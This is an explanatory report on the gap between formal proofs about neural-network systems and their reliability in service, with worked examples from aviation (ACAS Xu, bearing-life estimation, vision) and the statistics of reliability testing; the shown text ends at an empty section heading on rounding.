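# From formal guarantees to reliable AI in aviation, defence, medicine and power grids

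## Formal guarantees, operational reliability and the assumptions that connect them

A formal guarantee about an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a property proved, or bounded by calculation, for a mathematical model of the system under stated assumptions. For example, an engineer might prove that a neural network controlling a vehicle's brakes always keeps the vehicle at least two metres from any obstacle, given a model of the brakes and a limit on sensor error. Operational reliability is the probability that the fielded system does its job without a harmful failure over a stated time or number of uses. The vehicle's maker estimates it by counting collisions and kilometres driven. Engineers in aviation, defence, medicine and electricity supply produce formal guarantees largely to support claims of operational reliability, but a proof alone is not enough to establish those claims.

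Frameworks for trustworthy AI from governments and standards bodies commonly list robustness, reliability and safety among the properties a system should have. These principles state aims without specifying which disturbances the system must withstand or how often it may fail. Researchers who prove properties of systems use the same words more narrowly. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) defines a safety guarantee as one that the system stays within a set of safe states, and a robustness guarantee as one that persists under bounded uncertainty, modelling error and disturbance. It defines reliability as keeping the guarantees with high probability despite random failures. A measured failure rate, by contrast, describes what a particular system did in particular conditions. A vehicle can run for years without an accident even if nobody has proved it safe,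 and having a safety proof does not rule out hitting a pedestrian whom its camera missed.

Policy writing often blurs the difference between formal guarantees and operational reliability. In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, written for the New Lines Institute, a think tank, Carchidi (2026) argues that complex machine-learning models lack the performance guarantees that safety-critical use requires. Carchidi uses "performance guarantee" to mean accuracy and consistency good enough for real conditions without regular human oversight. A theorem about a model would not by itself provide this guarantee, which concerns how the model performs in operation.

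### The vocabulary of proof and test

A specification is a precise statement of the behaviour that a proof or test must establish, such as "the gap to any obstacle never falls below two metres". Verification checks whether a system, or a model of it, meets its specification. Validation checks whether the specification and the finished system meet the need they were designed for. A vehicle that keeps the two-metre gap by staying parked would pass verification but fail validation, because it is no use as transport.

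Programs called verifiers do much of the proving. A verifier takes a model and a specification and returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer. It is sound if everything it reports as proved is true of the model it analysed. That model may be an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, while the vehicle's computer runs a compiled program that rounds them.

The operational design domain is the declared range of conditions in which a system has to work and for which its makers gathered evidence, such as dry roads in daylight below 50 km/h. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) represents a closely related concept, the "target operational domain", as a probability distribution over driving scenarios, because a failure rate depends on how often each scenario occurs as well as on which scenarios are possible. A worst-case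 theorem, by contrast, holds for a set of conditions however often each occurs. Rare conditions make the domain hard to write down. In December 2025, as Carchidi recounts, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals, and a number of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the streets with their hazard lights on. The company halted operations for the day.

### Why testing runs out

The case for proofs begins with a calculation about tests. Suppose that harmful failures occur independently and at a constant rate of p per hour. The chance of seeing none in t hours is then e^(−pt). A tester who has seen no failure, and wants 95% confidence that the rate is below p, needs a test so long that a system failing at rate p would have survived it at most 5% of the time:

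e^(−pt) ≤ 0.05, so t ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, the test must run for about three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel reduces this to about 342 years. If one failure occurs during the test, the required time rises from about 3/p to about 4.7/p hours, where p is the maximum acceptable failure rate per hour. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that classical confidence measures how severely the test would have challenged an unreliable system. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the tested system is reliable.

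*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993 by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, made the general case. Life-critical systems, they noted, have historically had to meet failure probabilities of about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. They argued that software has a failure rate, even though it does not wear out and is either correct or incorrect, because it receives random inputs. If each input has a probability q of triggering a fault, and K inputs arrive per hour, the probability of failure within t hours is 1 − (1 − q)^(Kt), which is very nearly 1 − e^(−Kqt). The exponential law used above therefore applies to software too. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for the first failure in testing would be 1.14 million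 years on one machine, or 114 years on ten thousand.

Butler and Finelli then examined the ways around this, one of which was the reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the failures seen while programmers find and fix bugs. They used data from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to about 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. They fitted a line to the logarithm of these figures and extended it. If the program received ten inputs a second, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the 10⁻⁹ target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the same calculation gave between 45,000 and 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the line stays straight that far out.

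Redundancy looked more promising. Three teams each write a version of a program, and a voter takes the majority answer. If each version fails on one execution in a million, and the versions fail independently, two of them fail together about three times in 10¹² executions. At one execution a second, that is roughly a 10⁻⁸ chance of failure in an hour. Butler and Finelli showed that if independence is not assumed, the hourly figure could lie anywhere between zero and about 10⁻². Testing cannot determine where in that range it lies. If single versions fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour and joint failures occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand times more often than independence predicts, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Joint failures were frequent enough to observe in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed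 together far more often than the independence model allowed.

Butler and Finelli identified an exception to their argument. If a system receives one input a day and can be tested at a tenth of a second per input, the same calculation requires only 1.32 years of testing. Flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, so they gain nothing from this. The argument makes proofs more attractive partly by ruling out alternatives, but it provides no experimental support for them. Butler and Finelli wrote that experiments can show whether formal verification beats redundancy only at low or moderate levels of reliability. Above those levels, the choice rests on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiment.

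Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics. In this approach, an assessor starts with a probability distribution over the unknown failure rate (the prior) and updates it on the evidence. Starting from a prior meant to express near ignorance, they found that after t₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving a further t hours is t₀/(t + t₀). A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing thus has an even chance of running for another thousand. They then asked what an assessor would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after a thousand hours without failure, that the median time to failure is a million hours. In the least demanding solution they examined, the assessor must already give the system a 46% chance of surviving a million hours before the test begins.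 Nearly all the confidence must therefore come from sources other than a short test.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and judged its basic message still valid, though some details had changed. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the doubt was now whether to trust the test equipment and the means of deciding which answers are right. They also explained that the reliability that can be validated depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. They rejected the common reading that their paper set one numerical limit for all software, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. Their position is compatible with *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, in which Ashmore (2014), writing at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued that engineers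 can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. The dispute is about how high a reliability can be quantified, and 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for complex software is still far beyond what can be demonstrated.

### How far prior evidence shortens the test

Developers usually have evidence from design reviews, simulations, and sometimes proofs, and a natural objection to the 342,000-year figure is that this evidence should count. Zhao and colleagues worked out how much it can count without making the assessment too optimistic. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below ε", rather than a complete prior. It considers every prior compatible with that belief and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

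When a test of n hours shows no failure, the most pessimistic prior puts all the favourable belief exactly at ε and all the remaining doubt just above p, the rate that the assessor wants to rule out. (Zhao and colleagues count miles; the algebra is the same for hours.) If θ is the prior confidence, the confidence c after the test is

c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Solving for n gives the length of the test. The table shows this length for a claim of one failure in a billion hours at 95% confidence, given a prior belief that the true rate is a hundred times lower.

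| Prior confidence in a rate of 10⁻¹¹ per hour or less | Failure-free hours needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| None used (classical test) | 3.0 billion | 342,000 |
| 50% | 2.97 billion | 339,000 |
| 80% | 1.57 billion | 180,000 |
| 90% | 0.75 billion | 86,000 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

Cutting the test to a quarter of its length can make a project with a modest reliability target feasible, but a target of a billion hours would still require 86,000 years of testing. The last row is awkward because an assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no test, so the conclusion comes entirely from the prior. Zhao and colleagues accept that some reliability targets will stay too high to verify in practice.

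The argument therefore depends on where the prior comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the fraction of similar systems, similarly proved free of safety faults, that turned out to be free of them after long service. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collects this evidence, including records of how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. They also pointed out that a proof bears on the probability that software has no faults of the relevant kind, which they call the probability of perfection. It does not directly support a particular non-zero failure rate.

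The calculation also assumes that one hour of operation is statistically independent of the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined this assumption for the protection system of a nuclear power plant and concluded that it can make an assessment extremely optimistic. If successes tend to come in runs, software with an undesirably high failure probability can easily get through a long test without failing. A companion analysis, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence and allows for correlated tests will eventually become less confident as failure-free results accumulate, because the results come to look more like a sign of correlation than of quality. The same analysis found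 that assuming independence is sometimes the cautious choice. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, add that the most pessimistic prior for one claim may not be the most pessimistic for another, so an assessor cannot reuse one pessimistic prior for every claim.

Evidence also loses value when conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues considered an autonomous vehicle tested in winter and then operated in summer. In their numerical example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter and wants to show a failure probability below one in a thousand per scenario. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then provide as much evidence as about 120 failure-free summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence because it does not reduce the assessor's doubt about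 how the two seasons compare. In this example, the vehicle stays the same and the new season is probably easier. Their method does not yet cover software updates, which would need a separate argument.

### The rule that carries a guarantee into the world

A proof escapes the 3/p arithmetic because it covers every case in the model at once, including the cases no tester would live to see. What it covers, though, is the model. Li and colleagues set out the missing step for cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls physical equipment. They describe a situation by four things: the real system w, its environment e, the model m, and the offline material x that went into the design, such as training data. An abstract guarantee Ĝ is a property of m and x. An operational guarantee G is a falsifiable claim about w and e. An assumption A concerns all four together, and their rule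 is

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) and (w, e, m, x ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

where "⊨" means "satisfies". If the model has the property and the assumptions are true, the real system has the corresponding property. Their example of an assumption is the absence of distribution shift: the data that the system meets in service follow the same distribution as the data its builders trained and calibrated it on. This could be true, and a test could show it to be false. If it is false, the proof is still valid mathematics, and nothing follows about the machine. The machine may behave well anyway, but then the proof is not the reason to expect it.

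The rule is a piece of logic and treats assumptions as simply true or false, whereas an assessor usually has only a degree of confidence in them. Littlewood and Strigini had already dealt with this in 1993, using an idea from fault-tolerant design called assumption coverage, the probability P(A) that an assumption holds. A cautious assessor supposes that the system fails whenever the assumption does. If a proof rules out failure as long as A holds, what remains is

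P(failure) ≤ 1 − P(A)

A proof therefore supports a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ by this route only if its assumptions fail no more than once in a billion cases, and an engineer who wants to establish that by observation again needs about 3/p cases without a failure. The proof can still help, because a limit on sensor error is a narrower thing to test than the behaviour of a whole vehicle. Littlewood and Strigini thought that tests on individual components could probably supply the coverage figure for assumptions about how hardware fails. But the uncertainty is now in the assumptions, so it is useful to know what they are.

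Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024: 43 on verification, 36 on control, and 25 on runtime assurance, which covers monitoring and recovery during operation. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from these papers. They first marked the passages that state a guarantee, an assumption or the consequence of breaking one, then tagged each passage with one or more topics, and finally grouped the assumption tags into four broad categories. Two people coded a sample of 10–20% to check consistency.

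Of the 637 assumption tags, 53.8% concerned modelling, including how the system was abstracted and whether the model was faithful to it. External constraints such as the environment and other agents made up 19.0%, physical matters such as actuators and starting conditions 18.7%, and sensing and perception together 8.5%. Perception was also less prominent among the assumptions behind safety guarantees than among those behind feasibility or performance. One would expect the reverse if missed obstacles are a common way for vehicles to cause harm. Assumptions specific to neural networks were rare even where the system contained one. Some papers do state their assumptions properly. One safety proof explicitly assumes that no more than a set number of sensor measurements go missing in any window of a given length, and a fielded system can count the missing measurements.

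These figures describe how researchers write, and the survey draws only cautious conclusions beyond that. The broad "abstraction" tag may include assumptions that belonged under sensing. A paper with a page limit may omit conditions that an engineering team would document. The survey also left out human interaction, real-time scheduling and security, as well as papers with no obvious guarantee, papers too similar to others in the collection, and assumptions too vague to be false. It is decent evidence that a reader who wants to apply a safety theorem from this literature will often have to work out the sensing conditions alone, but it is not evidence that 8.5% is too low for any particular aircraft or medical device.

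### The premises of the argument

Written out in full, the argument from a proof to a reliable system in service has four premises:

1. The proved property captures the harm. The specification has to rule out the events that people actually fear, and a convenient mathematical stand-in may not.
2. The running program matches the model. The verifier analysed one object, and the hardware executes another, with its own number format, libraries and order of operations.
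3. Attackers and data stay within the assumptions. A proof that small changes to an image cannot alter a classifier's answer holds only up to a certified radius, the size of change it covers. Many statistical guarantees need exchangeability, meaning that old and new cases could swap places without changing their joint probability.
4. The component's guarantee carries to the whole system. A verified controller still depends on sensors, communications and other controllers for which there may be no proof.

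Doubts about these premises add up. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the four but does not know how the doubts are related, the assessor can claim only 80% confidence that all four hold. Developers in regulated industries may have to present such premises, and the evidence for each, in an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

When an assumption fails, a person or a monitor that hands control to a simpler backup has to catch the failure before it does harm. Some industries plan for this from the start. Littlewood and Strigini cited guidelines for the British nuclear industry that did not let anyone assume a failure probability better than 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, so separate, redundant mechanisms had to provide any further reliability. Two safeguards that each fail once in ten thousand demands fail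 together once in a hundred million if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli showed that testing can do little to establish this independence, and an assessor has good reason to doubt it when a monitor uses the same camera as the controller it checks.

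## Choosing the property to prove, with examples from aviation

The argument's first premise is that the proved property captures the harm. A verifier can check only conditions on a network's inputs and outputs, so the premise depends on how much of the harm an engineer can express in that form. Researchers in aviation have tried to do this for collision avoidance, maintenance and vision, with very different results.

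### How a verifier proves a property

A neural network is a sequence of layers of neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted values from the layer before it and applies a simple function to the sum. In most of the networks discussed here, that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The engineer gives the verifier a set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for all of them. The verifier then tries to find an input that breaks the condition or to prove that none exists.

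Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, explained their verifier on a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose x can be any number from −1 to 1, and y must never exceed 1.5. No test can try every value of x, so the verifier passes bounds through the layers instead. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because it allows h₁ and h₂ to both reach 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

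Splitting the problem into cases removes the slack. If x is zero or more, h₂ is zero and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is zero or less, h₁ is zero and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the requirement holds. If the limit had been 0.8, the search would have found a counterexample such as x = 0.9.

Better bounds can sometimes make the split unnecessary. Over this range, h₁ never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and h₂ never rises above (1 − x)/2. These sloping bounds both depend on the input x that the neurons share, so the x terms cancel when the bounds are added, and the total is exactly 1. In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the true functions accumulate from layer to layer, so the verifier still has to split.

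Splitting makes verification slow. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. Methods can be complete or incomplete, and either kind can be sound. A complete method, given enough time, always returns a proof or a counterexample, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. An incomplete method computes bounds and stops, which is much faster, but it may return "unknown" for a property that is true.

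*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual contest between tools. Thirteen tools were tested on 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. They gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, which discouraged guessing. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines sloping bounds with case-splitting on a graphics processor. SobolBox, by contrast, samples inputs and reports that a property holds if the sampled outputs appear to rule out a violation. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are unsound.

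The largest network in the contest was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. The organisers set 18 problems on it, some of which let only a single pixel change. Network size is therefore a poor guide to how much a proof covers, and a network's inclusion in the contest does not mean that the tools solved its problems. Architecture also affects how hard a network is to verify. Another benchmark uses vision transformers, a more recent type of image network. Its proposers considered the usual designs too hard to verify, so they cut theirs to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. These small networks classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and the property to prove is that changing every pixel by 1/255 of the brightness range leaves the answer the same.

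### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

Large commercial aircraft carry a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and advises a manoeuvre. Its planned successor is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), whose version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises horizontal turns. The designers modelled each encounter as a sequence of decisions under uncertainty, computed the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table. The table took more than two gigabytes, and they worried that certified avionics hardware would not have enough memory for it, so they trained neural networks to reproduce it. The final set of 45 networks needs less than three megabytes.

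The system has seven inputs. One is the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and another is the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, which the designers reduced to nine values. They trained a separate network, with 300 ReLUs, for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the remaining five inputs, which are the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The advisory with the lowest score is the best.

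Developers had already run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a finite sample cannot rule out a bad advisory between the sampled points. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to cover the untested points too. It first assigns a value to every neuron, temporarily letting some values break the ReLU rule. It then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only after five repairs have failed to settle it. Once Reluplex had split about a tenth of the neurons, tighter bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others, so it avoided most of the 10⁹⁰ cases.

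The team wrote ten properties. The table gives seven of them, and the other three held on the one network each concerned.

| Situation and required behaviour | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Held on 41, timed out on 4 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 |
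| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Held on all |
| Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Held |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Failed |

Proving the first property took about 110 hours of computing on the 41 networks where it held. The two failures led to opposite decisions. In the last row, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would correct it. In the second row, they judged the networks acceptable and the property too strict. The networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, so after a turn they may prefer another turn even when the intruder is far away. When a verifier finds a conflict between a network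 and a specification, a person has to decide which is wrong.

All ten properties concern one decision at one moment. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) distinguishes such guarantees from guarantees about behaviour over time, which also need a model of how the aircraft moves. An aircraft that receives a sensible advisory every second may still collide, because each turn changes the next situation. The properties also leave out sensor errors, delays before a remote pilot or autopilot responds, and turns by the intruder. Katz and colleagues recognised this and proposed combining their method with work on aircraft motion to check that following the advisories avoids collisions. They also warned that Reluplex's soundness was not guaranteed because it used rounded arithmetic.

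### What happened when the aircraft moved

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, studied networks inspired by ACAS X. They used verifiers to bound the advisories a network could give in each region of the input space, then traced every way an encounter could unfold if the aircraft's motion stayed within set limits. They proved that networks for horizontal and for vertical manoeuvres were safe within those limits. When they relaxed the limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters. The guarantee therefore depends partly on how closely aircraft keep to the assumed motion, which flight data can test.

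Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the 45 networks themselves. They generously assumed perfect sensors, instant and exact obedience to each advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their method works backwards from near mid-air collisions, defined as states in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They divided all such states into about 1.27 million small sets. For each set, they computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the advisory that leads there, and repeated the step. If a chain reaches back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, where the system is not yet active, a complete path to a near mid-air collision exists.

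To make this feasible, they rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before feeding them to the networks. The search usually found a failure in under a minute, and the original networks also failed when the encounters were replayed without rounding. In one encounter, a slow aircraft began its turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range and still could not get clear. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In a third, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right seconds before the near-collision, when the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input scale.

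Assuming that the sensors and the pilot perform well makes these failures more convincing, because neither can be blamed, but it makes a proof less convincing, because the proof doesn't cover their errors. Bak and Tran proved safety under narrower conditions, but only for the version of the system that rounds its inputs. One proof fixed the speeds of the two aircraft at 200 and 185 feet per second. Another let the intruder's speed vary but required the aircraft carrying the system to fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (roughly 1,100 to 1,300 kilometres per hour), which is faster than an airliner cruises. The proofs also check separation only once a second, while two aircraft closing head-on at the higher speeds can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second. At 964 feet per second, Bak and Tran found a failure in the original networks.

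They then compared their method with random simulation. Among aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulations drawn evenly from the operating range found about 17 near-collisions on average, or one in 88,000. When the aircraft were changing relative altitude, about one simulation in 21 million found a near-collision. Random testing would have missed many of the failures that the backward search found, including all those at high speeds. Because the simulations were drawn evenly, these rates do not predict how often near-collisions would happen in real traffic.

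The developers measured safety differently, by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without the system over a large sample of realistic encounters, in which intruders could manoeuvre and sensors were noisy. A system can do well on this measure and still cause some near-collisions that would not otherwise have occurred. Bak and Tran's examples are enough to show harm if harm means any collision that the system brings about, but not if it means more collisions than there would be without the system. The examples also do not prove that compression caused the collisions, because the search ran the networks and not the original table. They do show that none of the ten earlier properties, even where it held, ruled out either kind of harm.

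Neither Katz and colleagues nor Bak and Tran report that any aircraft carried these networks in service, and both describe them as an early prototype. Development of ACAS Xu continued, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites performance standards for it that RTCA, a US avionics standards body, issued in December 2020. The case therefore provides evidence about a research prototype and the methods people tried on it, but no operational failure rate. The 2026 competition still tested verifiers on all 45 networks, with ten single-moment specifications.

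Some verifiers can now prove properties that hold over time, though on a much smaller scale. One benchmark in the same competition concerns a controller for a small quadrotor drone. Its designers also trained a Lyapunov function to behave like stored energy. If the function's value falls at every step, the drone must settle into its target state. Proving that the value falls in a single step, from every state in a region, therefore covers all later steps. Ladner and colleagues list this benchmark at 275 parameters and six inputs. The benchmark models the drone's motion with another small neural network, trained to approximate the physics, so the guarantee depends on how good that approximation is.

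### Bearings and the ForMuLA project

In April 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a joint study on using formal methods to assure machine learning. Its example is a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings from sensor readings over time. Ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance, so they can correct an error before the aircraft flies, but an estimate that is much too long could leave a worn bearing in place.

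Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, turned the requirements into formal properties, and Collins contributed three versions of the network to VNN-COMP. They have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. The competition materials contain three kinds of property:

- Robustness: if 2 to 16 of the readings change by 5% to 40%, the estimate stays within a set range.
- Monotonicity: if readings shift in one direction by 5% to 20%, the estimate moves only in the expected direction.
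- "If-then" rules: if the readings lie in given ranges, the estimate lies in a given range.

Engineers can defend each of these on physical grounds. More wear should not raise a bearing's estimated remaining life, and noise in a few readings should not change the maintenance plan. But the robustness and monotonicity properties apply only around particular cases, which a script picks at random from the test data. Even the widest robustness property allows changes to no more than 4% of the inputs. A network that always output "1,000 hours" would satisfy the robustness properties, and it would also satisfy the monotonicity properties if they require only that the estimate never rises with wear. Only the if-then rules could expose such a network, so the connection between the proof and the harm depends mostly on them. Writing these rules requires someone to know the right answer for a range of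 conditions.

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that the demonstrations provided concrete evidence on stability, robustness and intended behaviour, while statistical methods addressed data quality. It identifies scalability as the unresolved difficulty and calls for more research before the tools can handle models with many inputs. EASA did not recommend a particular tool. The project showed that formal methods can supply part of the evidence for this kind of component. Maintenance records would be needed to show whether bearings fail less often as a result.

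### Bounding the error everywhere

Collins later tried to prove a property much closer to "the network gives the right answer". *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes a way to bound generalisation error, which is the network's error on inputs it did not see in training. Developers usually estimate this error statistically, with a stated level of confidence. Clavière instead aims for a bound that holds at every point of the input space.

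The method divides the space into regions and uses a verifier to try to prove that the error stays below a threshold throughout each one. Where the proof fails, it generates more data and divides the region into smaller ones, using rules that limit the amount of new data. The verifier uses abstract interpretation, which passes whole sets of values through the network, much like the bounds in the two-neuron example. Collins demonstrated the method on an avionics function.

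The method suits networks with a small number of bounded inputs, because the number of regions to check grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into ten slices gives 100,000 regions, while doing the same to the 400 inputs of the smallest bearing estimator gives 10⁴⁰⁰. The method also needs a source of correct answers. If a network replaces a table, the table provides them, but a developer who wants more data on worn bearings may have to run more bearings until they wear out. To bound the error between known answers, an engineer must also know something about how the true function behaves there, such as how fast it can change.

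The partition method provides strong evidence that a network does what its reference does, but someone must separately show that the reference is safe. Even a network proven to match the ACAS Xu table exactly would repeat every unsafe advisory in the table, despite having no generalisation error. A network that matched the table only approximately could still pick a different advisory wherever two scores nearly tie.

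Small, well-defined inputs also made verification useful at Boeing. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) describes how he and colleagues applied a verifier called Marabou to a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction within 2,750 metres, but found that it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Cofer, who works at Collins, concluded that developers could already make progress on networks with a few scalar inputs, each with a known minimum and maximum. Some of these networks replace an existing method only to save memory or computing time, and he thought it might be possible to show that such a network has no unintended behaviour.

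Regulators' research has been more cautious. The US Federal Aviation Administration's report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published in June 2026, reviews verification and validation methods for airborne AI. It finds continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence, and it recommends new AI-specific standards and further work on in-flight monitoring. The project ran from September 2021 to September 2024 and ended before Clavière presented the partition method.

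### Images and the missing specification

The harm was easy to define for ACAS Xu because "closer than 500 feet" is an inequality about a physical distance. A camera supplies only pixel values, and an image for VGGNet16 has 150,528 of them. Nobody can write conditions on those values that include every image of a runway, even in rain or at dusk, and exclude every image of a motorway. Such conditions would already be a runway detector, so there would be no need to train one. Cofer called perception a strength of neural networks and also the hardest thing to verify, because of both the size of the networks and the requirements.

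Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take an image that the network classifies correctly and prove that changing the pixels by less than a given amount never alters the answer. This is a reasonable minimum, since a detector that loses the runway when every pixel changes imperceptibly is hard to trust. But each proof covers only images close to the original, so no number of proofs around images of German traffic signs would show how well a network recognises foreign ones. A VNN-COMP benchmark on traffic signs used three images for each of its three networks. One of these networks recognised 96% of German test signs, 88% of Belgian ones and only 82% of Chinese ones, even though its designers had limited the foreign tests to types of sign that also occur in Germany.

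Developers of vision systems for aircraft therefore rely largely on data. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, studied a network that detects other aircraft by camera, following an earlier project on visual landing guidance. They treat the performance guarantee as statistical, holding only if the images in flight follow the distribution that developers identified from the requirements. The set of training and test images then serves as part of the specification, and someone has to judge whether it is complete. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024), by Airbus Protect and two partners, tested methods for judging completeness. None could separate the factors that affect it, and all needed careful interpretation by experts.

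One way to address the specification problem is to describe image changes in terms a pilot would recognise. The MLEAP consortium distinguished changes to pixels from changes to objects, scenes and whole scenarios. An engineer might write a formula that takes a clear image and produces the same view with the camera tilted by up to two degrees, or with fog of a given density. The verifier then works with two physical numbers, tilt and fog density, instead of 150,528 pixel values, and the property becomes "the network still finds the runway for every tilt and fog density in this range". This property is much closer to the harm engineers want to prevent. The approach assumes that the formula reproduces real fog, that the starting images are representative, and that the engineers have thought of the changes that matter. The guarantee doesn't cover any change they left out, which might include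 rubber marks on the runway.

A more ambitious approach is to model the camera itself. Researchers train a generator, a network that turns a few numbers into an image, and connect its output to the network under test. The combined network has only the generator's few inputs, so a verifier can check it as it did ACAS Xu. One VNN-COMP benchmark, for an aircraft that taxis by camera, uses a generator with four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers for other variations in the scene. Researchers can then state properties about the aircraft's actual position, which they cannot do using pixels alone.

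The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. If no setting of those last two numbers produces a wet taxiway at sunset, the theorem does not cover that scene. In another benchmark, the generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The property to prove is that the two distances agree. But the designers trained the two networks together, so a proof shows only that they are consistent with each other, and both could be wrong about a real road.

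People have to measure whether a generator covers the views that a real camera will meet, and the arithmetic of testing applies again. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one real image in a million falls outside the generator's range, a team would need about three million independent real images, all within that range. It would also need a reliable way to decide whether each image is in range. Successive frames of a video are nearly identical, so they would not count as independent.

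## Differences between the verified model and the deployed program

The argument's second premise is that the running program matches the model. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, while the deployed program rounds almost every intermediate result. The results usually agree to several decimal places, but the proof is supposed to cover every input in a set, including those where a tiny difference changes the decision.

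### How rounding changes a sum

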